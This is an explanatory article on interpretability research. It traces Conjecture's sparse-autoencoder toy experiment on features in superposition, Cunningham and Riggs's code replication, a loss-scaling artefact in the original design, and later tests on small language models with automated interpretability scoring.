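# Cunningham and Riggs's replication of Conjecture's sparse-coding toy-model results

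## What Cunningham and Riggs replicated, and why

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into parts a person can understand. One of their common tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the internal activity of the first. On 13 December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published an interim report called *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. In their main experiment, they made artificial "toy" data by mixing known components, and found that a sparse autoencoder could recover those components from the data alone. They released no code. On 2 June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, who posts as Hoagy, and Logan Riggs published their own version of the toy experiment, with code that anyone could run.

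### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A layer of a neural network holds its state as a list of numbers, one per neuron. Researchers can interpret the layer neuron by neuron if each neuron tracks one property of the input, but neurons often seem to track several. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, one neuron responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron that responds to only one subject monosemantic. A researcher learns little from seeing that a polysemantic neuron is active, because any of several unrelated things could have activated it.

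In 2022 the favoured explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents one property of the input. If there are more features than neurons in the layer, the features cannot each have their own neuron, and their directions cannot all be at right angles. The layer can still represent all of them along slightly overlapping directions, as long as only a few are active at a time. Each neuron then contributes to many features and so looks polysemantic.

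Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed at Anthropic that this can really happen. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list x of n made-up feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then to restore the list. The squeeze multiplies x by a matrix W. The restoration multiplies by the transpose of W, adds a bias b and, in one version, applies a ReLU, the function that replaces every negative number with zero:

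x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature value was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise was drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, the network kept the m most important features and dropped the others, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were always active. When the features were sparse (mostly zero), the network with the ReLU stored extra ones at an angle to each other, and could fit five features into two dimensions.

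A layer with two neurons and three features is enough to see the mechanism. Let the features be French text, computer code and dates, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- French: a = (1, 0)
- code: b = (−0.5, 0.87)
- dates: c = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the code feature is active, with strength 2, the layer's state is 2b = (−1, 1.73), so both neurons are nonzero. Taking the dot product of this state with each feature's direction gives −1, 2 and −1, and applying a ReLU recovers the correct strengths, 0, 2 and 0. If French and dates are both active at strength 1, the same steps give 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which are the right features at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the layer's state is zero. Superposition therefore loses much more information when features are common than when they are rare.

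Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues show this with a network that has one on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. This is partly why Anthropic gave up on designing networks with neurons that each respond to one feature, and turned to extracting features from trained ones.

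Researchers have since challenged the premise more strongly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its classic examples. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Some neurons may appear to mix unrelated concepts because researchers look only at what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that activates for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, and in both cases pushes the model towards the word "John". They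 found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's activity as sparse autoencoders did. However, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*.

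All of this is relevant to how closely the toy data resemble a language model. It can't overturn the toy experiment itself, because the experimenters put the features into superposition themselves.

### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

The standard ways of simplifying data cannot find features in superposition. Principal component analysis, the best known, looks for perpendicular axes along which the data vary most. A space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular axes, so a method of this kind can never return more than n directions. In the example above, it would return two axes for three features. If the three features are equally common, equally strong and active one at a time, even the choice of those two axes would be arbitrary, because the data vary by the same amount in every direction.

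Sparse coding instead looks for a set of directions, as many as necessary, such that each data vector is a weighted sum of only a few of them. The limit to a few is needed because the same vector can be written as infinitely many different sums. For example, (−1, 1.73) equals 2b, but because a, b and c add up to zero, it also equals a + 3b + c, 2a + 4b + 2c, and so on. Of all the sums with no negative weights, 2b uses the fewest directions and has the smallest total weight (2, compared with 5 and 8 for the other two shown).

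That determines the weights once the directions are known. Finding the directions takes many data vectors. When one feature is active at a time, the vectors in the example fall on three rays from the origin, and each ray gives one feature's direction. When several features are active at once in hundreds of dimensions, nobody can pick out the rays by eye, and the computation is hard too. Even when the directions are known, finding the sparsest weights is NP-hard in general, and no known fast method works in every case.

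A sparse autoencoder approximates sparse coding with relatively little compute. It has one hidden layer, usually wider than its input. Each hidden unit computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the input, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. Each unit also has one direction, and the autoencoder's output is the sum of these directions weighted by the activations. Training pushes the output to match the input, while an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the hidden activations, pushes most of them to zero. After training, researchers take the units' directions, called the dictionary, as candidates for the features.

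The autoencoder computes its feature weights with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, while older sparse coding algorithms refine an answer over many rounds. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the older methods first, but came to see the autoencoder's weakness as an advantage. A simple autoencoder can train on billions of examples, and a stronger algorithm might find features that the network under study could not use, because that network also runs on matrix multiplications and simple non-linear functions.

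### The interim report

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested this simple autoencoder on toy data with twice as many ground-truth features as dimensions. With suitable settings, it learned a dictionary close to the features they had used to make the data.

Cunningham and Riggs reported the result with "slight surprise", and their doubt was reasonable. The training objective rewards only good reconstruction and small activations, and a dictionary might score well on both without recovering the true features. The couple of other researchers they had spoken to who were working on the problem hadn't found the outcome obvious either. Their own experiments also gave grounds for doubt, since with too weak an L1 penalty the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but recovered the features badly.

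Cunningham and Riggs found more reason for optimism in theory than in their intuitions. They cited a textbook proof by Wright and Ma that minimising the L1 norm can recover sparse combinations of features, and a 2022 paper by Whittington and colleagues on autoencoders that recover true features under constraints including sparsity and non-negativity. But recovering a combination is a narrower task than learning the feature directions from scratch, and neither result guaranteed that this network, trained by gradient descent on these data, would learn them.

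The three wanted to tell interpretability researchers quickly that they could skip the elaborate algorithms, at least on toy data. They had also run the method on a small language model, but the plots looked too different from the toy ones for them to tell whether they had found real features. They published what they had without waiting to understand the difference, so that others could work in parallel. They left out the code to save effort on an interim result, and said it would accompany any final report.

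Sharkey later defended the decision. Conjecture's policy at the time was to publish quick, scrappy results, and it drew criticism that Sharkey thought undeserved. Sharkey estimated that the report brought forward work on superposition by 0.1 to 4 months. The low end is plausible because a commenter from Anthropic wrote under the report that a group there was already training autoencoders for sparse coding, using simpler synthetic data.

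The team published without code, so readers couldn't look up details missing from the text. One commenter noticed a pattern in a plot that made little sense unless the training loss contained a division by the number of dimensions. The team replied that the L1 term was indeed an average, that they had forgotten to say so in the methods section, and that they had now corrected the text.

### The replication post

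By June 2023 the three had left Conjecture, and their code was still proprietary. Cunningham and Riggs gave this as the reason for sharing their own code, so that others could test and extend the method. Their post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, is a few hundred words long, most of them acknowledgements, plans and captions. The main content is in the code and three pairs of plots, each showing the original beside the replication. One pair shows how closely the learned dictionary matches the true features, another counts the hidden units that never activate, and the last compares dictionaries with larger ones. Cunningham and Riggs gave no numerical measure of how well the plots agree, so readers have to compare them by eye.

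Cunningham and Riggs replicated only the toy-model half of Conjecture's interim report. In the README of their public repository, *Sparse Coding*, Cunningham describes a single script that replicates this "first half". The language-model half was harder to repeat because the model was also proprietary, so Cunningham added instructions for training a similar small model.

Riggs wrote the first replication notebook, Pierre Peigné supplied some of the code that generates the data, and Sharkey, one of the experiment's original designers, answered questions. Because the replicators rewrote the experiment, the replication is good evidence that the original result did not come from a bug in Conjecture's code. It is weaker evidence that the design was sound, since they set out to copy it.

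Cunningham and Riggs also credited replications to Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and, most recently, Adam Shai, but didn't describe what either had found. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's interim report before it was published.

Logan Riggs also publishes as Logan Smith. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) grew out of the replication. Its conference page lists him as Logan Smith, while a citation record has "Smith, Logan Riggs". People often cite the paper's 2023 preprint as "Cunningham et al."

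The post also sets out plans for the following days and weeks, in the run-up to SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Cunningham and Riggs wanted to repeat the newer results on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Sharkey (2023) had announced those results on 30 April in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, after finding that a minuscule language model gave plots much closer to the toy ones. Cunningham and Riggs also planned to use automated interpretability, in which one language model writes and tests explanations of another's parts, to check whether the directions from sparse coding are easier to understand than neurons. They hoped to get the method working on larger models too. Two weeks later, on 16 June, they published *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, which used a network with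 32 residual dimensions where Sharkey's had 16.

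## How the toy experiment works and what the replication showed

Cunningham and Riggs followed Conjecture's design for the data, the autoencoder and the scoring.

### The toy data

The ground-truth features are 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. According to *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 1* (2024), a later rebuild of the experiment, the code generates each feature by drawing 256 numbers from a normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length. The typical toy experiment has fewer than 10 features, according to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), so 512 is a lot. Two random directions in 256 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 1/16, positive or negative, so each feature overlaps slightly with nearly every other.

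Each data vector x is a weighted sum of features f₁ to f₅₁₂:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₁₂f₅₁₂

On average, about five of the weights are nonzero, and the code draws each of those uniformly between 0 and 1. The dataset holds about 15 million such vectors, according to Robert Huben's *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a plain-language guide Huben wrote with help from Cunningham and Riggs.

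Some features are more common than others. The code multiplies the probability of the i-th feature by λ to the power i, with λ a little below 1, then rescales all the probabilities so that vectors again average five active features. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (2024), the sequel to the rebuild, uses λ = 0.99. With that value, the most common feature is active in roughly one in 20 vectors and the rarest in one in 3,400. Even the rarest would then appear thousands of times in 15 million vectors.

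Conjecture's team also wanted some features to occur together, as they do in language. Their code draws correlated numbers from a normal distribution, one per feature. It converts each number to its percentile, a value between 0 and 1, and uses that as the feature's starting probability. It then applies the decay and rescaling, and activates each feature separately with the resulting probability.

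A commenter asked whether this correlates only the features' probabilities, so that once those are known, whether one feature is active has no bearing on whether another is. Sharkey agreed. How much this matters depends on how often the code draws the correlated numbers, and Conjecture's description fits two readings. If the code draws them once for the whole dataset, the probabilities never change and the features fire independently. If it draws them afresh for every vector, features do tend to fire together, but far more weakly than French text and gendered nouns do. Even for two features whose percentiles always rise and fall together, seeing one active multiplies the chance of the other by only 4/3, say from 1% to 1.3%, because the mean of the square of a uniform number is 1/3 and the square of its mean is 1/4.

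On either reading, the toy result is about features that occur almost independently. *Part 2* compared datasets with and without correlated features and found that autoencoders reconstructed the correlated data better but recovered its true features slightly less well.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder has J hidden units. It computes their activations c from the data vector, and then its output x̂ from the activations:

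c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

W is a matrix of encoder weights, and b is a list of biases. The columns of D are the dictionary, with one direction per hidden unit. Conjecture's team fixed the length of each column at 1. Otherwise the network could shrink all its activations and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the sparsity penalty without making the activations sparser.

Training minimises

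L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty: ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the activations, since none of them can be negative, and the coefficient α sets how much they cost. (In its code Conjecture divided the penalty by J, which caused trouble later.)

One matrix multiplication can untangle 512 overlapping features because the overlaps interfere little at this scale. An encoder that already has the right directions can take the dot product of x with each. For an inactive feature, the result should be zero, but overlaps with five active features typically shift it by about 0.08. An active feature has an average weight of 0.5, so a slightly negative bias followed by a ReLU removes most of the false signals and keeps most of the true ones. The experiment tests whether training finds these directions.

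### Scoring a dictionary

A learned dictionary lists its directions in no particular order, so nobody can compare it with the true features entry by entry. Conjecture's team used mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each true feature, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine to it, and then averaged those cosines over all G true features:

MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature exactly. Suppose that there are three true features in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and that the autoencoder has learned directions at 10, 120 and 200 degrees:

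| True feature | Closest learned direction | Angle between them | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10° | 10° | 0.98 |
| 120° | 120° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 240° | 200° | 40° | 0.77 |

The average is about 0.92, which looks like near-perfect recovery even though the third feature is off by 40 degrees. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, asked Conjecture for the full distribution of cosines because a middling average could mean that the autoencoder has partly learned every feature, or that it has learned some and missed the rest. Sharkey agreed that the distribution would be worth seeing.

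MMCS also leaves out any learned direction that isn't the best match for some true feature. As Conjecture's team pointed out, a dictionary with many duplicate or junk directions can still score 1.

A useless dictionary still has an MMCS above zero. Among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.19 by chance. *Part 2* reports 0.17 for principal component analysis on data without correlations, so that method did no better than guessing. K-means, which sorts the vectors into clusters and takes the centre of each, reached 0.56. MMCS scores from spaces of different sizes are not comparable, because a random direction is much more likely to land near a feature in three dimensions than in 256. This is why principal component analysis scored 0.42 in the *Part 1* example, which has six features in three dimensions.

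### Recovery of the true features

The most important plot is a heat map of MMCS by dictionary size and penalty coefficient α. With a dictionary of 512 units, Conjecture's autoencoders recovered the features well for α between about 0.03 and 0.3, a tenfold range that is wide enough to find easily by trial and error. A weaker penalty left too many units active, and a stronger one left too few.

The method also tolerated dictionaries that were too large. With α at 0.1, dictionaries from one to eight times the true size recovered the features almost completely, and the score fell only slowly beyond that. This is encouraging for work on real networks, where nobody knows the number of features in advance and it is natural to guess high.

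In Conjecture's heat map, larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties, so the region of good recovery ended in a diagonal edge. Conjecture's team concluded that researchers would have to search over both settings at once. Cunningham and Riggs's heat map has the same diagonal edge.

The team also tried a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise added to its input. It also recovered the features, usually with a very slightly lower score, but the amount of noise needed more careful tuning than the L1 penalty did. The replication did not include this variant.

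### Signs of success without the answer key

MMCS with the true features can only be computed on toy data. For real networks, Conjecture's team proposed three other ways to tell whether a dictionary had the right size and penalty. Cunningham and Riggs compared plots for two of them.

One measure was the number of dead features, hidden units that had stopped activating. (The plots cap the count at 100.) A unit that never activates receives no gradient through its ReLU, so it normally stays dead. When a dictionary has fewer units than there are true features, every unit is useful and training tends to keep it active. When it has more, some units are surplus and the L1 penalty can stop them from activating. Conjecture saw almost no dead features in dictionaries at or below the true size. The largest dictionary with the largest penalty that still had no dead features was within the range where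 MMCS was highest.

A strong penalty can also produce dead features in a dictionary of the right size, so they could mean that either the penalty or the dictionary is too large. *Part 2* tracked their number during training and found that it levelled off in dictionaries of a suitable size but kept rising in oversized ones, which might help to tell the two causes apart.

The other replicated plot shows MMCS-with-larger, which compares a learned dictionary with larger learned ones. Because there is only one correct set of features, two autoencoders that have both found it must have matching dictionaries, whereas incorrect dictionaries can differ in many ways. If the smaller dictionary is too small, it should learn blends of features that the larger one keeps separate, and the similarity should fall. If both are too large, their surplus units will point in unrelated directions, which also lowers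 the average similarity. Similarity should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is exactly the right size.

Conjecture's team said they found this peak, but Huben read their plot as showing high agreement over a wide range of settings, including some with too few units. The highest value seemed to be at half the true size, with α = 0.18. Huben guessed that small dictionaries learn the true features one by one, starting with the most common, rather than learning blends. A half-sized dictionary would then contain 256 true features, all of which a larger dictionary would also have.

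The frequencies in the toy data make this guess plausible. With λ = 0.99, the 256 most common features account for about 93% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder with 256 units would gain little by learning blends instead of those features. *Part 2* also reports that undersized dictionaries sometimes learned a feature and later lost it, probably to make room for a more important one.

If Huben is right, MMCS-with-larger can show that a dictionary's features are reproducible but not that the dictionary is complete, which is what Conjecture's team wanted to know when they used the metric to choose a dictionary size. Cunningham and Riggs compared each dictionary with at most the next two larger ones, while Conjecture averaged over every larger one, so the two plots don't measure quite the same thing.

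The third proposed sign, which the replication did not compare, was "loss stickiness". As α rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly flat for a while and then jumps. The L1 term also has a flat stretch, and MMCS is high where the two stretches overlap. Conjecture's team took the logarithm of each loss, standardised both and added them to get a single score. By early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had marked the method as deprecated in a set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. When asked why, Sharkey gave no theoretical reason but called the way they had combined the losses "pretty cursed", and added that full recovery was hardest to tell from partial recovery in this plot.

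### The diagonal was an artefact

The diagonal edge in the heat maps came from the loss function. Conjecture's code averaged the activations over the J hidden units where the usual formula adds them up, so the loss it minimised was

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_J)

If an autoencoder has recovered all 512 features, adding 3,584 units that never activate changes neither the reconstruction nor the sum of the activations. But the dictionary size J rises from 512 to 4,096, so the penalty per unit of activation falls to an eighth of its previous value. Multiplying α by eight restores the old penalty. A dictionary of 512 with α = 0.1 and one of 4,096 with α = 0.8 therefore train under the same effective penalty, α/J ≈ 0.0002. On a plot with logarithmic axes, settings with equal α/J lie on a diagonal line.

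This explains why bigger dictionaries seemed to need bigger penalties, and probably explains some of the slow decline in recovery as dictionaries grew. With α fixed at 0.1, a dictionary eight times the true size had about the same effective penalty as a correctly sized one with α at 0.0125, which is below the good range. The MMCS-with-larger plot has a related problem because it compares dictionaries with the same α but different effective penalties.

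When Conjecture's report came out, the commenter Charlie Steiner suspected that the loss contained a division. Steiner reasoned that useless extra dictionary entries shouldn't change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong. Sharkey defended the averaging as a way to make the two settings independent, since it would keep the sparsity term from changing greatly relative to the reconstruction term whenever the dictionary changed size.

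That would be true if a larger dictionary had proportionally more active units. But in the toy data, about five features are active regardless of how many units the autoencoder has, so averaging creates the dependence Sharkey wanted to avoid.

The division remained until June 2023. While extending the work to a small transformer, Cunningham and Riggs noticed that the diagonals followed a constant ratio of dictionary size to α, and Huben plotted this ratio. When they removed the division, the lines became vertical, meaning that one value of α worked across a broad range of dictionary sizes. Sharkey later called the choice to divide "pretty silly of me", since it had made good settings harder to find than necessary, and credited Riggs, from memory, with identifying the problem.

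The main result still holds. For any single dictionary size, dividing by J only relabels the α axis, so the autoencoder recovers the features at the true size as well as it appeared to. But the range of 0.03 to 0.3 doesn't carry over to code that sums the activations. Cunningham and Riggs copied the loss along with the rest of the design, so they got the same diagonal. Someone looking only at the plots could easily have taken this agreement as confirmation that the diagonal was a property of sparse coding, but Steiner got further by considering how the formula should behave.

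### Doubts about the toy data

Most of the other criticism under Conjecture's report was about whether the data resembled anything inside a language model. Steiner thought that twice as many features as dimensions was too few. Lieberum agreed, and expected a network with so few features per dimension to arrange them mostly in opposite pairs, two to an axis, with little interference between pairs. Lieberum then noticed that this couldn't happen in Conjecture's data, where the directions were random, and became less sure of the argument. Sharkey still accepted the broader criticism, and thought that real networks were probably in a regime of "strongly interfering" superposition, which might explain much of the mismatch between the toy plots and the language-model plots.

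Sharkey and colleagues responded in their 2023 slides by raising the ratio to eight. They kept 512 features, which leaves 64 dimensions, so the typical overlap between two features doubles from 1/16 to 1/8. They also replaced the exponential decay in feature frequency with a power law, and planned to try higher ratios.

Ryan Greenblatt raised the issue of feature scale. Every toy feature has a direction of length 1 and a weight between 0 and 1, so none is systematically stronger than another. Features in a real network may differ in strength, and a weaker one should be harder to find because leaving it out adds less to the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Sharkey conceded that there was "no principled reason" for equal scales and suggested making some features systematically weaker than others.

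Greenblatt also asked why the team had put the features into superposition by hand instead of training a small network to do it, as Elhage and colleagues had. Sharkey answered that such networks spread their features roughly as far apart as possible, that random directions in 256 dimensions give about the same result, and that drawing them at random avoided training another large matrix. This argument seems weakest at the ratio Conjecture used, two features per dimension. If Lieberum was right about opposite pairs, a trained network would arrange features at that ratio quite differently from random directions. Sharkey told an Anthropic researcher in the same thread that these comments had reduced Sharkey's confidence in the generator, but was unsure whether the difference mattered for this experiment. Sharkey was more enthusiastic about Greenblatt's other suggestion, which was to train a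 network to compute with features in superposition and then try to decode them, as a middle ground between toy data and language models.

Conjecture's team had themselves cautioned that real activations may contain noise, which the toy data lack. They also noted that a real feature might be a spread of nearby directions, and suggested imitating this by adding jitter to the true features.

A commenter also suggested checking for false positives by running the method on data that plainly have few features, such as random points in a square, to see whether it would report many anyway. Sharkey was curious too, but neither Conjecture's report nor the replication includes such a control. A control like this would have been most useful for MMCS-with-larger, because the argument for that measure depends on there being a true set of features for the dictionaries to agree on.

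## From toy data to language models

After the toy experiment, Conjecture's team tried the autoencoder on a small language model, where they could rely only on indirect signs of success: dead features, loss stickiness and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that if the toy data resembled real activations, the plots for the two should look alike, but the plots looked quite different.

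### 100,000 features in 256 dimensions

The team trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text. It had 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream (the running vector that all its blocks read from and write to). They then trained autoencoders on the activations of its MLP layers, the layers of neurons inside the blocks. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, and the combined loss had no clear peak that would indicate a good setting. In the layer the team took as representative, no hidden units died, even in the largest dictionaries.

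On the toy data, units began to die once the dictionary outgrew the true number of features. By the same reasoning, the language model would have more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each residual dimension. The team told readers to take this estimate with "a very heavy pinch of salt", but considered its implications. If the ratio was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them, and building models without superposition would be more attractive.

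The inference was weak even on the team's own evidence. Surplus units die only if training continues long enough. In the model's first layer, the team saw dead features at a dictionary size of around 10,240, and wondered whether the larger dictionaries had too few only because they needed more training. Dividing the L1 penalty by dictionary size probably made this worse. At the same α, a dictionary of 100,000 had about 1/200 of the effective penalty of one with 512, so the penalty pushed its surplus units toward zero much less strongly.

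Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many people had read too much into it despite all the qualifications. Sharkey thought leaving out the number, or the language-model results altogether, would have avoided the misunderstanding.

The team suggested the choice of layer as one possible explanation for the mismatch. MLP activations are mostly positive, while the toy features pointed in every direction. The team proposed either making the toy features positive or switching to the residual stream, where activations can be positive or negative. Cunningham and Riggs's group eventually switched to the residual stream.

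### A much smaller model

In January and February 2023, Sharkey and colleagues tried again with a tiny model that still had six layers, but only 16 residual dimensions and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. This time the language-model plots looked much more like the toy ones. The team estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the third MLP layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron.

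They suspected that the earlier autoencoders had been severely undertrained. This was a reasonable guess, but they had also shrunk the language model and changed the toy data, so any of these changes could have produced the better match.

The team also began to look at what the features responded to, and their slides list a random sample of 31. One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to the 9 in twentieth-century dates, and another to Greek letters. The team marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded to both "Eqs" (short for "equations") and fragments of words about the brain. From labels like these, they estimated that the layer had roughly 600 features that a person could easily name.

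### Two kinds of learned feature

Cunningham and Riggs repeated this work in June 2023 with a slightly larger model, with 32 residual dimensions and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. They trained it for about nine hours on four graphics cards. It was a poor language model, with a loss of 5.13, which is equivalent to choosing among about 170 equally likely tokens at each step.

As on the toy data, small dictionaries agreed well with larger ones. The average similarity fell as the dictionaries grew, but this didn't mean that they had stopped finding real features. When Cunningham and Riggs plotted each feature's similarity score, they saw two separate peaks. Some features had an almost exact match in the larger dictionary, with a cosine near 1. Others had a best match of only about 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions would give in a space of this size.

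In *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, Huben examined the lower peak using six autoencoders with 256 to 8,192 hidden units. The low scores had almost the same distribution as scores between two dictionaries of random vectors. More than 90% of the features in the 256-unit dictionary had a close match in a larger one, compared with under 25% of those in the 4,096-unit dictionary. The number of matched features rose with dictionary size, but the number of unmatched ones rose faster.

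Huben suggested that the unmatched features might be dead, might be fitting noise, or might be real features that the larger dictionary had missed, but had no evidence to choose between these explanations.

The division has held up in larger studies, though it now looks less like a split between features and noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders across random seeds, models and layers. Reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions depended mostly on the features that recurred, and the others had little effect. But the unstable features lay mostly within subspaces that did recur. Different training runs may therefore be dividing the same region of activation space in different ways, which can't be detected by comparing single directions.

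Cunningham and Riggs also checked how many neurons each feature involved. Some accounts of superposition predict that an MLP feature will use only a few, because the neurons' non-linearity can then filter out noise. They used an index that equals 1 when a direction has all its weight on one neuron and 128 when the weight is evenly spread. Random vectors averaged 82, features with poor matches 83, and features with good matches 85. With two exceptions, the learned features were at least as spread out as random directions. The autoencoder had clearly done more than rediscover individual neurons, but its features were not concentrated in a few neurons as predicted.

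The evidence on undertraining was mixed. Agreement between dictionaries rose with more training, but so slowly that Cunningham and Riggs couldn't tell whether it would ever become complete. Although the overall rise was small, the number of features with a match above 0.9 grew significantly.

Later evidence makes Sharkey's suspicion more plausible. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders from different random seeds on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but agreement between the dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an MMCS of 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level. Liu found a similar delay in language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. An autoencoder can therefore look fully trained from its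 loss long before its features have settled.

### Checking features by hand

Similarity scores can show that a feature recurs, but not whether it is meaningful. In July 2023 Riggs examined individual features in Pythia-70M, a public language model from the research group EleutherAI, and described them in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*.

One feature seemed to respond to the dollar sign that opens a formula in the typesetting system LaTeX. To test this, Riggs put different words in front of a dollar sign. The word "sold" sharply reduced the activation, as it should if the feature distinguishes mathematics from money. Riggs then tried every token in the vocabulary in front of "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and those that lowered it most were mostly related to money. Removing the feature's direction from the model's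 activations changed its predictions mainly for LaTeX-related tokens. The feature involved between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred, depending on the cutoff.

Riggs had deliberately chosen a feature that was more than a single monosemantic neuron. Because that feature might not be typical, Riggs also spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features with the highest similarity scores. Features with lower scores tended to look more polysemantic, and most of those with the lowest scores were dead, activating fewer than ten times in 500,000 tokens. This supported the first of Huben's explanations. But after training other dictionaries on more data, Riggs found more low-scoring features that seemed meaningful, so the third explanation was right for some of them.

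### Scoring features automatically

Two minutes per feature is too slow for thousands of features, and a researcher who hopes to find meaning may be generous. Cunningham therefore used an automatic method that OpenAI had published earlier in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and pick the 20 on which the feature is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 five of these, with the feature's activation on every token, and ask for an explanation of what the feature responds to.
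3. Give GPT-3.5 only the explanation, and ask it to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five from the top 20 and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the feature's autointerpretation score.

Cunningham scored between 40 and 150 features from each dictionary. On an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the sparse-coding features scored higher on average than neurons or random directions. They also scored higher than directions from principal component analysis and independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data are least normally distributed. The first 30 or so principal components were easy to explain, but the rest scored no higher than neurons.

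The scores depend on the explanation as well as the feature. GPT-4 explained one feature as responding to dollar signs in financial data, and this explanation scored 0.38. On a list of prices, the feature was active on the pound, euro and dollar signs, most strongly on the pound. An explanation that mentioned currency symbols would probably have scored higher.

Sparse-coding features may also have an unfair advantage, because each has a bias, almost always negative, that removes noise by setting weak activations to zero. When Cunningham removed the bias, the features still did better than neurons and random directions, and adding a similar bias to the random directions didn't noticeably help them. The features' better results therefore seemed to come mostly from their directions. However, this dictionary had 2,048 entries for 2,048 neurons, so the test didn't show that sparse coding could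 find more directions than there were neurons.

The method at first seemed to fail on the residual stream, because the learned features scored no higher than the default basis, which treats each of the stream's 512 numbers as a feature. This was odd, because the theory of superposition fits the residual stream better than it fits MLP layers.

Cunningham traced the result to the mixture of fragments. Some directions in the residual stream stay highly active throughout a passage of a certain type, such as one made up mostly of numbers. Suppose the activation of such a direction alternates between 7 and 9 on the top fragments and between 0 and 2 on the random ones. An explanation that only identifies the type of passage might lead GPT-3.5 to predict 8 throughout the first group and 1 throughout the second. The correlation over all the fragments would be about 0.96, even though the explanation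 predicts none of the variation within any fragment.

When Cunningham scored the top and random fragments separately, the learned features beat every baseline on both. This convincingly explains the null result, though Cunningham arrived at the explanation after seeing the disappointing scores. The separate scores also show how much the ranking of methods can depend on the test text.

### The September 2023 paper

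Cunningham, Riggs and Huben combined these lines of work in a paper with Aidan Ewart and Sharkey, who supervised the project. They focused on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They used one matrix both to detect features and to rebuild the input, so the dictionary D was the transpose of the encoder matrix W. Tying the weights halves the memory needed for them, and it reflects an expectation that the same direction should both detect and represent a feature. The L1 penalty was now a plain sum, without the division that had caused the diagonal artefact. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, far less computation than Conjecture had feared, although the models were small and the dictionaries had far fewer than 100,000 entries.

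The group compared 150 features from each method in each layer of Pythia-70M. In the early layers, sparse-coding features had clearly higher autointerpretation scores than all four baselines (principal components, independent components, random directions and the default basis). By layer 4 they were about level with independent components, and in the last layer they scored barely higher than the baselines. The group suggested that later features may be more complex. They also suggested that a feature near the output may be easier to explain by the words it makes more likely, which GPT-4 was not given.

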